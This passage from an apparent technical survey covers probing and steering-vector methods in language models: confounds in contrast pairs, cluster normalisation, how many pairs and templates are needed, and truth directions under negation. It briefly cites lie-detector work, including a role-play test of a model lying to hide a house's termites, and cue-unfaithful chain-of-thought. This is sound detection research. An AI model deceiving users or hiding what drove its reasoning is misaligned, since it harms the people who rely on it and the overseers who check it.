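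Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe that finds Alice's opinion in the differences may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the label. The result therefore does not prove that the model represents what Alice believes. They still expect more elaborate consistency rules to have similar problems, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and those beliefs obey the same rules as knowledge. Burns had argued that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are many.

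### Do models represent such combinations in general?

The match behind κ is an XOR ("exclusive or"), a property that is true when exactly one of two others is true. "Yes" with "Banana" and "No" with "Shed" fall on one side, and "Yes" with "Shed" and "No" with "Banana" fall on the other. Laurito and colleagues assume in their derivation that models have separate directions for such combinations, and cite a post on the forum LessWrong as evidence.

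In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained "not". A linear probe on the activations of Llama 2 13B could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether a prompt contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". A model has no obvious use for that combination. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the names and the negation but not the combination, so the model's representation of the combination seems to result from training.

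One commenter proposed that the combination is a side effect of how the model computes each feature. Each computation may come out slightly different when the other feature is present, for instance because the two compete for attention, and a probe can pick up any systematic difference. Interactions arise the same way in the attention example with short and long templates.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Another commenter ran a similar test on a different model with product reviews. Probes detected each of the two features with over 90% accuracy but the combination with at most 75%. A probe that only detects whether at least one of the features is present already scores 75%, since it is wrong in one of the four cases. In a test of the very small model Pythia-70M, accuracy on the combination rose above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

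Marks also found that the combination appeared only from about the sixth principal component onward, while negation and the speaker's name appeared on the first and third. If κ is typically that small, it will rarely exceed a strong concept vector. But in a contrast pair, truth depends on whether the label word matches the correct answer, so the model has to compute it from the same kind of combination. If the model is unsure of the answers, *v* may be small as well.

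### What labels change

A researcher who knows the answers can subtract the false text from the true one, which multiplies every term by *y*:

*d* = *v* + *y* λ + *y* *h* κ

If the answers are balanced, λ cancels in the average. The vector κ behaves like any other counterbalanced confound, so if Alice is right in a share *r* of the questions, the mean is

*v* + (2*r* − 1) κ

If Alice's opinion is random, *r* is 0.5 and κ cancels, apart from chance imbalances. In the last column of the table, for example, the four differences average to (4, 0, 0). If Alice is right 80% of the time, 0.6κ remains. If she is right 20% of the time, the mean contains −0.6κ, so the vector points partly towards disagreeing with her.

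Even 0.6κ can determine the classification. In the example, the mean at 80% is (4, 0, 3.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with truth. Suppose we use it to classify the normalised differences by the sign of the dot product. A question whose correct answer is "Yes" but on which Alice says "No" has the difference (4, 0, −6), and the dot product is 16 − 21.6 = −5.6, so the classifier answers "No". It gives Alice's answer on every question and is therefore right 80% of the time, although truth is the larger component of the mean. With these lengths, the classifier always matches Alice if she is right more than about 72% of the time.

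Probes trained with labels, here by logistic regression, offer a partial check. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, but they report accuracy on the training examples, which a probe with thousands of weights can fit even when it has learned little. Laurito and colleagues held out 30% of their data. On Mistral 7B, logistic regression reached 94% accuracy with randomly planted words and 85% with randomly planted opinions, while contrast-consistent search stayed near chance at 53% and 56%. So the activations still contained the answer when the unsupervised method missed it, as the formula predicts. But logistic regression can choose a direction that avoids κ, which a plain average can't do, so these figures are weaker evidence about the mean difference vector.

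*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a labelled average. For each multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly when honest, the method subtracts the average activation on the wrong options from the activation on the correct one, then averages these differences over questions. On a new question, it picks the option whose activation has the largest projection onto this average. The paper presents this within-question contrast as an answer to the concern of Farquhar and colleagues. By the formula above, the contrast removes an opinion only if the opinion is unrelated to which option is correct. If the correct options tend to be the ones that an authority in the text endorses, the average keeps the endorsement.

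The labels can also be systematically wrong. Suppose a researcher orders the pairs by popular belief, which is right on 90% of the questions. With balanced answers, the mean contains 0.8*v*, plus the full effect of matching popular belief. More questions of the same kind won't fix this. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related difficulty for supervised methods, since researchers can label what they believe to be true but not what the model knows.

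### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove κ without labels. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations of each pair instead of subtracting them. The contributions of truth, the label word and κ cancel in this average because each enters the two members with opposite signs. What the members share, such as "Banana" or "Shed", remains. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, then groups the pairs by these averages.

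Within each cluster, the method normalises the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately. The mean of the differences is λ + κ in the cluster where *h* is +1 and λ − κ in the other. Subtracting each cluster's mean leaves *y* *v* in both. Burns and colleagues normalised by template in the same way, but they already knew the templates, while this method has to find the groups by clustering. Once the texts are normalised, a researcher can run contrast-consistent search or take the principal component as usual.

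Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews containing either random dictionary words or Alice's stated opinion, and evaluated 50 probes for each. They normalised the test data in the ordinary way because new texts may not belong to any of the clusters found in training. The table gives the accuracy for Mistral 7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search, ordinary normalisation | 53% | 56% |
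| Contrast-consistent search, cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component, ordinary normalisation | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component, cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% |

Clustering helped greatly in the random-word experiment. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helped contrast-consistent search but hardly changed the principal component. Results on five other models were broadly similar, with smaller gains in the opinion experiment than in the random-word one. In Phi-2, clustering made the probes worse in the opinion experiment.

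Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result for Alice's unstated dislike of companies. None of their contrast-consistent search probes for Mistral 7B learned her wrong answers, even though the model's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. They suspect that model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla is about ten times as large.

Cluster normalisation also didn't reduce the sensitivity to prompts. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, the principal component reached 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 79% with the literal or the professor prompt, and clustering changed none of these figures. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts. The answer was therefore about equally readable in each case, and the prompts seem to have changed how much it stood out among the differences. Laurito and colleagues stress that the method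 also cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Like ordinary normalisation, the method relies on balanced answers, but they must be balanced within each cluster. If Alice is right 80% of the time, the correct answer is "Yes" for 80% of the texts in her "Yes" cluster, so subtracting the mean also removes 0.6*v*. If she is always right, it removes truth along with her opinion. The method also leaves any change that the shared feature makes to *v* itself. If truth has a different effect in texts that end in "Banana", that difference between the two clusters remains.

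The version of the search in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) produces eigenvalues that indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature. In the example with Alice, truth and her opinion would probably both stand out, so the researcher would at least know that there were two candidates, though not which one was truth.

### Tests on newer models

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with more realistic distractions. The task was to decide which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem is correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation or a different grammatical tense. Most methods lost over 10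 percentage points of accuracy with the professor, but their accuracy changed by at most 5 points with the punctuation and 2 points with the tense. This fits the idea that *v* and κ compete, and that a feature lowers accuracy only if it is prominent enough.

They also used datasets without planted features. In a set of political statements, political leaning and truth were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

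One of the failing methods used truth labels from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. A probe can't learn to ignore political leaning from those examples, because they contain none. κ cancels only if the labelled pairs include the distracting feature and that feature is unrelated to the answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the mathematics problems with the professor. It did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation, either for contrast-consistent search or for the principal component. This may be because Alice's opinion was always one of two fixed sentences, whereas the professor's answer was a different number in every problem. The feature that misleads the probe is whether that number matches the first or the second solution, and the averaged activations may not form two clusters that reflect this difference.

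## How many templates and topics, and how to tell that there are enough

Even when the pairs are labelled and balanced, the average must include enough of them for each pair's peculiarities to cancel. The number needed depends on how similar the difference vectors from individual pairs are.

### A rule of thumb for the number of pairs

Let *m* be the long-run mean, the vector that the average would approach with unlimited pairs of the same kind. Each difference vector is *m* plus a remainder that changes from pair to pair. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the remainder usually lies almost at a right angle to *m*, so *m*, the remainder and the difference vector form a right-angled triangle. If the difference vector has a cosine similarity of *c* with *m*, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the remainder relative to that of *m*:

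*r* = 1/*c*² − 1

Averaging *n* independent differences leaves *m* unchanged and divides the squared length of the remainder by *n*. The mean difference vector therefore has a cosine similarity with *m* of about

1/√(1 + *r*/*n*)

If *c* is 0.3, then *r* is about 10, and the remainder in a single difference is more than three times as long as *m*. Averaging 94 pairs reduces the remainder to a third of the length of *m* and raises the cosine to 0.95. The table gives the number of pairs for other cases.

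| Cosine of a single difference with *m* | Pairs for 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 103 | 223 | 1,183 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 94 | 498 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 49 | 259 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 17 | 88 |

Nobody knows *m*, so a researcher has to estimate *c*. Directional agreement, the average cosine between the single differences and their own mean, is too high in small sets because each difference is part of the mean. For example, 25 unrelated vectors would each have a cosine of about 0.2 with their average. Averaging the cosines between every two differences is safer. If the differences have similar lengths, that average is about *c*², so a value of 0.09 means *c* is about 0.3.

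Comparing the mean difference vectors from two halves of the set gives the same information without an estimate of *c*. Two such vectors, each from a separate set of *n* pairs, have a cosine of about 1/(1 + *r*/*n*). If the two halves of a 200-pair set have a cosine of 0.8, then *r* is 25, and the vector from all 200 pairs has a cosine of about 0.94 with *m*.

### Convergence in experiments

Braun measured convergence on 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using activations from layer 13. For each behaviour, Braun averaged 500 multiple-choice pairs to get a reference vector, then compared it with the averages of random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

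The formula agrees with these results. Single differences were about twice as long as their mean for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The average projection of a set of vectors onto their own mean equals the length of that mean, so these ratios correspond to a *c* of about 0.5 and of less than 0.25. To reach a cosine of 0.95, the formula then gives 28 pairs for the easiest behaviours and at least 139 for the hardest. Consistent with this, Braun's curves rose faster for the behaviours that were easier to steer.

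The measured cosines are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If *c* is 0.2, an average of 150 pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the average of all 500 but only 0.93 with *m*.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) varied the number of pairs and measured how well the resulting vectors steered two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They report that returns diminish at around 80 samples in one passage and around 100 in another. They took their sample sizes from the Fibonacci sequence, and the gaps between sizes are too wide to locate the point exactly. Vectors from 160 samples and from the full set of 800 steered almost identically.

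The effect of steering can level off as pairs are added, before the direction stops changing. On average, even a vector from a single pair contains the whole of *m*, and more pairs only shrink the remainder. In tests by Hao and colleagues, the remainder mostly harmed unrelated abilities. A vector from one pair lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 60%, compared with 9.0% for five pairs and 7.4% for 55.

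### Directional agreement and reliable steering

Directional agreement also predicts how reliably a vector steers. Braun computed it from 250 pairs per behaviour and tested the vectors on 500 other questions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects, and steering moved the model towards the answer that doesn't show the behaviour on fewer of their questions. This happened on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the behaviour, and on about a third overall.

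The link with effect size may be partly mechanical. When differences point in conflicting directions, they cancel and leave a short mean vector. Braun added each vector at its full length, so a short one would steer weakly even if its direction were right. The share of questions that moved the wrong way depends less on length, so it is better evidence. Braun also notes that these results are correlations. If the model represents a behaviour along one consistent direction, that could explain both the agreement and the reliable steering.

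Agreement can be high even when the vector contains more than the concept. Suppose the label-word vector λ is three times as long as *v* and at right angles to it. If the right answer is always "Yes", every difference is *v* + λ, and agreement is perfect. If "Yes" and "No" answers are balanced, the differences are *v* + λ and *v* − λ, and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with their mean, *v*. The balanced set gives the right direction but has lower agreement, so agreement is only comparable between sets with the same design. The formula also overstates the number of pairs that an exactly balanced set needs, because λ cancels by design rather than by chance.

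### Convergence to the mean of the sampled contexts

The earlier variance calculation showed that adding pairs doesn't reduce a shared template's contribution, so that contribution is part of the long-run mean *m*. If every pair uses the same template, a cosine of 0.99 with *m* shows only that the estimate is precise for that template.

Braun compared seven prompt types for the same behaviours, built from three elements: an answer already filled in at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Some types converged quickly. With an instruction and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviours, which implies a *c* of about 0.7. But Braun wrote the instructions for each behaviour, not for each question, so the same wording recurs from pair to pair, which probably explains part of the agreement.

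If all seven prompt types led to the same context-general direction, their vectors would nearly coincide. Their cosines instead ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

| Prompt types compared | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|
| Answer filled in, with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All types with the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All types without the answer filled in | 0.32 to 0.44 |
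| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise can't explain these gaps. Each vector came from 250 pairs, and even if *c* were only 0.3, two independent sets of that size from one prompt type would give vectors with a cosine of about 0.96. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, notes that the comparison needs sets of about this size. With 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from one prompt type vary so much that the differences between types can't be seen. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from one prompt type have cosines above 0.99 with each other.

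The reading position explains some of the gap between prompt types. When the prompt already contains the answer, the model is about to write what follows it, and otherwise it is about to write the answer. But all the types without an answer share a reading position, and their vectors still had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another.

The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average. Behaviours that responded well to one prompt type's vector usually responded well to the others, with correlations often above 0.8. On single questions the correlations varied much more, and some were negative. Braun concludes that the prompts give different linear approximations of the same non-linear representation, and that the behaviour limits reliability more than the prompt wording does.

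A simpler account also fits, in which each vector is *v* plus a part specific to its prompt type, with *v* and the specific parts all at right angles to one another. A cosine of 0.07 would then mean that the specific part is about 3.6 times as long as *v*, yet both vectors would push the model equally far along *v*. Similar steering effects are therefore weak evidence that two vectors point the same way.

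### Cues, datasets and layers

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared vectors across wordings and subjects. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader or an unethical insider tip. A model's reasoning counted as faithful if it mentioned the cue. The vector was the mean activation on responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean on responses that didn't. The responses were not matched in pairs, so the two groups could also differ in question subject.

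In the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for the professor, the metadata and the insider tip had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. The grader vector had slightly negative cosines with all three. With the professor as the cue, the vector from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) had a cosine of 0.78 with the one from MMLU. The vector from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, had cosines of only 0.15 and 0.04 with those two. The smaller models showed no consistent pattern across cues.

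However, the vectors came from different layers. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer for each combination of model, dataset and cue based on how well a linear probe at that layer could detect the mention of a cue. In Gemma 3 12B, the grader vector came from layer 7 and the BBH vector from layer 3, while the vectors that agreed came from layer 10 or later. Vectors from different layers can be compared, but an early activation lacks most of the model's processing, so a low cosine could reflect a difference in cue, dataset or layer.

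They also built vectors from templated responses that either mentioned or ignored the cue, and read all of a model's vectors at the same middle layer. The average cosine between the vectors for different cues was then 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma 3 12B. In the 12B model, the grader vector had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the others. The choice of layer therefore probably explains much of the earlier disagreement, although the method of building the vectors also changed.

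Templated responses may raise the cosines if their wording is similar for every cue. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a separate network to generate steering vectors, reports similarities between the vectors of different concepts and attributes them to shared prompt templates and sentence structure. A researcher can check for this effect by using the same templates to build vectors for an unrelated concept. If those vectors are nearly as similar to the first concept's vectors as the first concept's vectors are to one another, the similarity comes from the templates.

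### Does steering transfer to other prompts?

In 2024, Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain multiple-choice questions and tested them on prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. They also tested conflicts between the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) and the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were usually easy to steer in the new one. The rank correlation between settings was 0.891 for Llama 2 7B and 0.694 for Qwen 1.5 14B. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, and for several behaviours it transferred poorly.

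Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and the success of transfer). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

The questions in these tests were still multiple-choice. In 2025, Hao and colleagues tested vectors on 540 new questions that resembled ordinary requests and so differed more from the ones used to build the vectors. Some asked the model to choose between two courses of action and others were open-ended. The vectors had no obvious effect on either model. The published curves average over all behaviours, so a few successes might not show, but adding more pairs of the original kind evidently didn't produce a vector that works everywhere.

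Successful transfer may be better evidence that the test setting is easy to steer than that the vector is context-general. When Nguyen and colleagues transferred vectors between cues, a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of the test setting's own vector, but only 0.11 with the transferred vector's effect in the setting where it was built. Across datasets, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. The vector from BBH steered on MMLU even though its cosine with MMLU's own vector was only 0.04. The shared test questions inflate the two high correlations, which fell to 0.41 and 0.75 when Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, though these smaller samples are also noisier.

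### Measuring the spread between templates

A set of pairs can show how much its vector depends on the template if the researcher plans for that comparison:

1. Cross every template with every topic, with the same number of pairs in each combination. Twelve templates, ten topics and four pairs per combination make 480 pairs. Balance the label words within each template.
2. Choose one layer and one kind of token for all the activations.
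3. Compute one mean difference vector per template, here from 40 pairs each.
4. Split each template's pairs into random halves and take the cosine between the two half vectors. This measures the spread between pairs.
5. Take the cosines between the vectors of different templates. If these are clearly lower than the spread between pairs can explain, the template matters.
6. Leave out one template at a time, average the vectors of the others, and compare the result with the vector of the template left out.

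Suppose the half vectors, from 20 pairs each, have an average cosine of 0.80, while vectors from different templates, with 40 pairs each, have an average cosine of 0.40. Set the squared length of the mean over all possible templates of this kind to 1. Let *t* be the squared length of a template's own departure from that mean and *p* the squared length of a single pair's remainder. Then

(1 + *t*) / (1 + *t* + *p*/20) = 0.80

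1 / (1 + *t* + *p*/40) = 0.40

The solution is *t* = 1.22 and *p* = 11.1. With *k* templates and *n* pairs in each, the mean difference vector has a cosine with the mean over all such templates of

1/√(1 + *t*/*k* + *p*/(*k* × *n*))

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Cosine with the mean over all such templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 0.95 |
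| 24 | 20 | 480 | 0.96 |

Extra templates help more than extra pairs. With only one template, the mean difference over the 480 pairs would have a cosine above 0.99 with that template's long-run mean, but only 0.67 with the mean over templates. Resampling pairs would not reveal this problem. The check in *CircuitSteer* (2026) has the same limit. It drew two random samples of examples from fixed pools, and the resulting vectors had average cosines with each other of 0.90 and 0.97 on its two tasks. Those vectors combine learned features and are not mean differences, but samples from one pool still can't show how a different kind of text would change the vector.

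The rule of thumb also applies to templates. If well-estimated vectors from different templates have an average cosine of 0.8, three templates are enough to reach 0.95. An average of 0.6 requires seven, and 0.4 requires 14. Cosines of 0.32 to 0.44, like those between Braun's prompt types without an answer, would require 12 to 20 templates.

The average cosine can hide a single template that behaves differently. In the worked example, each template's vector should have a cosine of about 0.6 with the average of the other eleven. If one template has a cosine near zero, the researcher should read its texts before including it. Even when a template's cosine is as expected, the average from the other templates may fail to separate its true texts from its false ones, so this is worth checking too.

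Topics need the same treatment, with one vector per topic. The crossed design uses the same ten topics in every template, so anything specific to those topics enters all the template vectors and makes them look more alike. A stricter test compares a vector built from half of the templates and half of the topics with one built from the remaining templates and topics.

The results should include the numbers of templates, topics, and pairs; the cosine between vectors from two halves of the same template's data; and the average and lowest cosines between vectors from different templates. A researcher who plans to use the vector on dialogues or long documents needs to include templates of those kinds. A confound present in every template would also keep the cosines high, so finding it requires other tests.

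## Contexts that turn the concept's direction: the case of negated statements

Averaging over many templates works when each template turns the concept's direction a little differently, so the turns cancel. But putting "not" into a statement can turn the direction of truth by a large angle, and in much the same way whatever the statement is about. Negation is the best-studied interaction of this size. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal* that Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth classifier on a model's activations using only affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated ones.

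### Four kinds of statement

Studying the effect requires a two-by-two design in which each fact appears in affirmative and negated forms, each with a true and a false version.

| Statement | Form | Truth | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Affirmative | True | Yes |
| Paris is in Germany | Affirmative | False | No |
| Paris is not in Germany | Negated | True | No |
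| Paris is not in France | Negated | False | Yes |

Averaging the activations over many facts gives one mean for each row. The affirmative truth direction *t*_A is the mean of the true affirmative statements minus the mean of the false ones, and *t*_N is the same difference for negated statements. Whatever "not" adds to true and false statements alike cancels in *t*_N. Half the sum and half the difference of the two vectors are

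*t*_G = ½ (*t*_A + *t*_N)

*t*_P = ½ (*t*_A − *t*_N)

so that *t*_A = *t*_G + *t*_P and *t*_N = *t*_G − *t*_P. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity direction *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones (polarity is the grammatical term for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). In the earlier notation, *t*_G is the concept vector *v*, and the interaction *g* is *t*_P in one form and −*t*_P in the other.

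The last column of the table suggests a possible source of *t*_P. If a model's activations encode only that "Paris" and "France" go together, they will separate true from false affirmative statements correctly, but will separate negated statements with the labels reversed.

### What mixing the two forms does

Suppose a share *q* of the pairs is affirmative and the rest are negated. The mean difference vector is then

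*q* *t*_A + (1 − *q*) *t*_N = *t*_G + (2*q* − 1) *t*_P

This is the formula for any counterbalanced confound, with *t*_P as the confound. It cancels when half the pairs are affirmative and half are negated, but 0.6 of it remains when 80% are affirmative.

For example, suppose *t*_A and *t*_N have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. If the general direction is the first axis and the polarity direction is the second, *t*_A is (0.50, 0.87) and *t*_N is (0.50, −0.87).

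| Share of affirmative pairs | Mean difference vector | Cosine with *t*_A | Cosine with *t*_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (0.50, 0.87) | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 80% | (0.50, 0.52) | 0.97 | −0.28 |
| 60% | (0.50, 0.17) | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 50% | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When 80% of the pairs are affirmative, the cosine with *t*_N is negative, so false negated statements score higher on average than true ones. In this example, this reversal happens whenever more than two thirds of the pairs are affirmative.

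Balancing affirmative and negated statements fixes the reversal, but the average then has length 0.5 and a cosine of only 0.5 with each of the two vectors it averages. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the length and the cosine both equal cos(θ/2), which is 0.87 at 60 degrees, 0.71 at 90 and 0 at 180. Suppose true and false affirmative statements lie three standard deviations apart along *t*_A, with equal scatter in all directions. A threshold halfway between them classifies 93% correctly. Along the balanced average, the gap shrinks to 1.5 standard deviations and accuracy falls to 77%. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the loss comes from the angle between the two vectors.

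Steering has a related limit. Adding *t*_G to the activation on "Paris is in Germany" moves it to the true side of the general direction but leaves its component along the polarity direction unchanged. Along these two directions, the result looks like the activation on a true negated statement.

A writer can also pair each statement with its own negation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" name the same city and country, and *t*_P cancels within the pair. The difference is *t*_G plus the effect of the word "not", which cancels in the average only if the negated statement is true in half of the pairs. With that balance, the mean is again *t*_G, because regrouping the same true and false texts into different pairs doesn't change the mean difference.

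### Training on statements and their opposites

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built several such datasets for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They negated statements about cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and they matched "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y", using number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. For city statements, negation also changed the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text, from 0.85 to −0.63, because the model still gave "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

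In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negated versions in early layers, at right angles to it somewhat later, and finally aligned with it. For the "larger" and "smaller" statements, the two directions were opposite in this model and the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the models represent both truth and something like close association, which matches truth in one dataset and contradicts it in the other.

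They then trained probes on one dataset, or on a dataset and its opposite, and tested them on all the others. Training on both improved average accuracy. For the city statements, most of the gain was on the negated Spanish statements, so the probe may just need training examples with "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved accuracy on the other datasets, which look nothing like comparisons of numbers. This is better evidence that opposites remove a feature other than truth.

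Marks and Tegmark also used the vectors to change the model's verdicts on Spanish translations. They added each vector to the activations on false statements and subtracted it from those on true ones. In the table, 0 means the verdict did not move, and 1 means it moved as far as it would if the statement's truth value changed. Each vector in the table is a difference of group means.

| Statements behind the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
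|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Including the opposite statements helped for cities but not for comparisons, which Marks and Tegmark call surprising. The angle between the directions may explain this. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger" and "smaller" separate in nearly opposite directions, so their average is short, and the experiment added it without rescaling. A short vector can still point the right way, which would fit the improved accuracy. In the larger model, the two directions align, and averaging changed almost nothing.

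### A general direction that transfers

These results did not settle whether a model has one general direction of truth or separate ones for different kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues studied this question using six topics (cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and scientific facts), each with 164 to 1,496 affirmative statements and their negations. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, at layer 12, where true and false statements separated most. They found a similar pattern in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B.

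They modelled each activation as

*a* ≈ μ + τ *t*_G + τ *p* *t*_P

Here μ is the mean of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and *p* is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Least squares gives both vectors at half the length defined above, because τ changes by 2 between false and true.

They tested the vectors on topics left out of the fit and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. The general direction had an AUC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction had an AUC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones.

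To look for further directions, they subtracted each dataset's mean from its activations, averaged the true and false statements separately, and ran principal component analysis on these averages. Two components explained over 60% of the variance and aligned with *t*_G and *t*_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third prominent component.

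Their classifier, TTPD, scores a statement along *t*_G and adjusts the threshold using another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. They trained it and the other classifiers only on simple statements, then compared them on unseen topics and on the model's own replies in role-play. In one role-play scenario, an estate agent with a sales target is asked about a house with hidden termites. The role-play test covered 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies.

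| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of group means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The training sets contained equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the difference of group means is the balanced average discussed above, with a fitted threshold. It came within 1.7 and 3.3 points of TTPD. It also transferred to role-play much better than logistic regression did, although that test used only 104 replies from one model.

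Many of TTPD's remaining errors came from the threshold. TTPD misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, although *t*_G perfectly separated the true city statements from the false ones. A single new statement has no paired statement to subtract, so its topic shifts the score.

Bürger and colleagues also tested the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. These separated along *t*_G but not along *t*_P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated, and TTPD classified 98% and 99% of them correctly without training on any. This is their main reason for describing the activations by *t*_G and *t*_P instead of *t*_A and *t*_N. A system that first sorted statements into affirmative and negated would have no suitable vector for the comparisons. This result depends on the model, since the directions are opposite in Llama 2 13B, where "smaller" behaves much like a negation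 of "larger".

### The angle changes with layer and model

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance *t*_G and *t*_P each explain at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 0.38 of it and *t*_G about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33 each, and in later layers *t*_G dominated while the share explained by *t*_P shrank. A probe they trained on affirmative city statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well from the middle layers on. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional account as describing one stage of the model's processing.

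Averaging at a later layer may reduce the polarity part more than any balancing does, because less of it is present there. But no layer suits every kind of statement. In the same model, truth became readable in early layers for simple facts, and in much later layers for arithmetic or for counting how many cities in a list lie in a given country.

Whether negation reverses the direction also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so these figures show where the probes stop ranking false statements above true ones, not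 where they become accurate.

### Looking for a second dimension in small models

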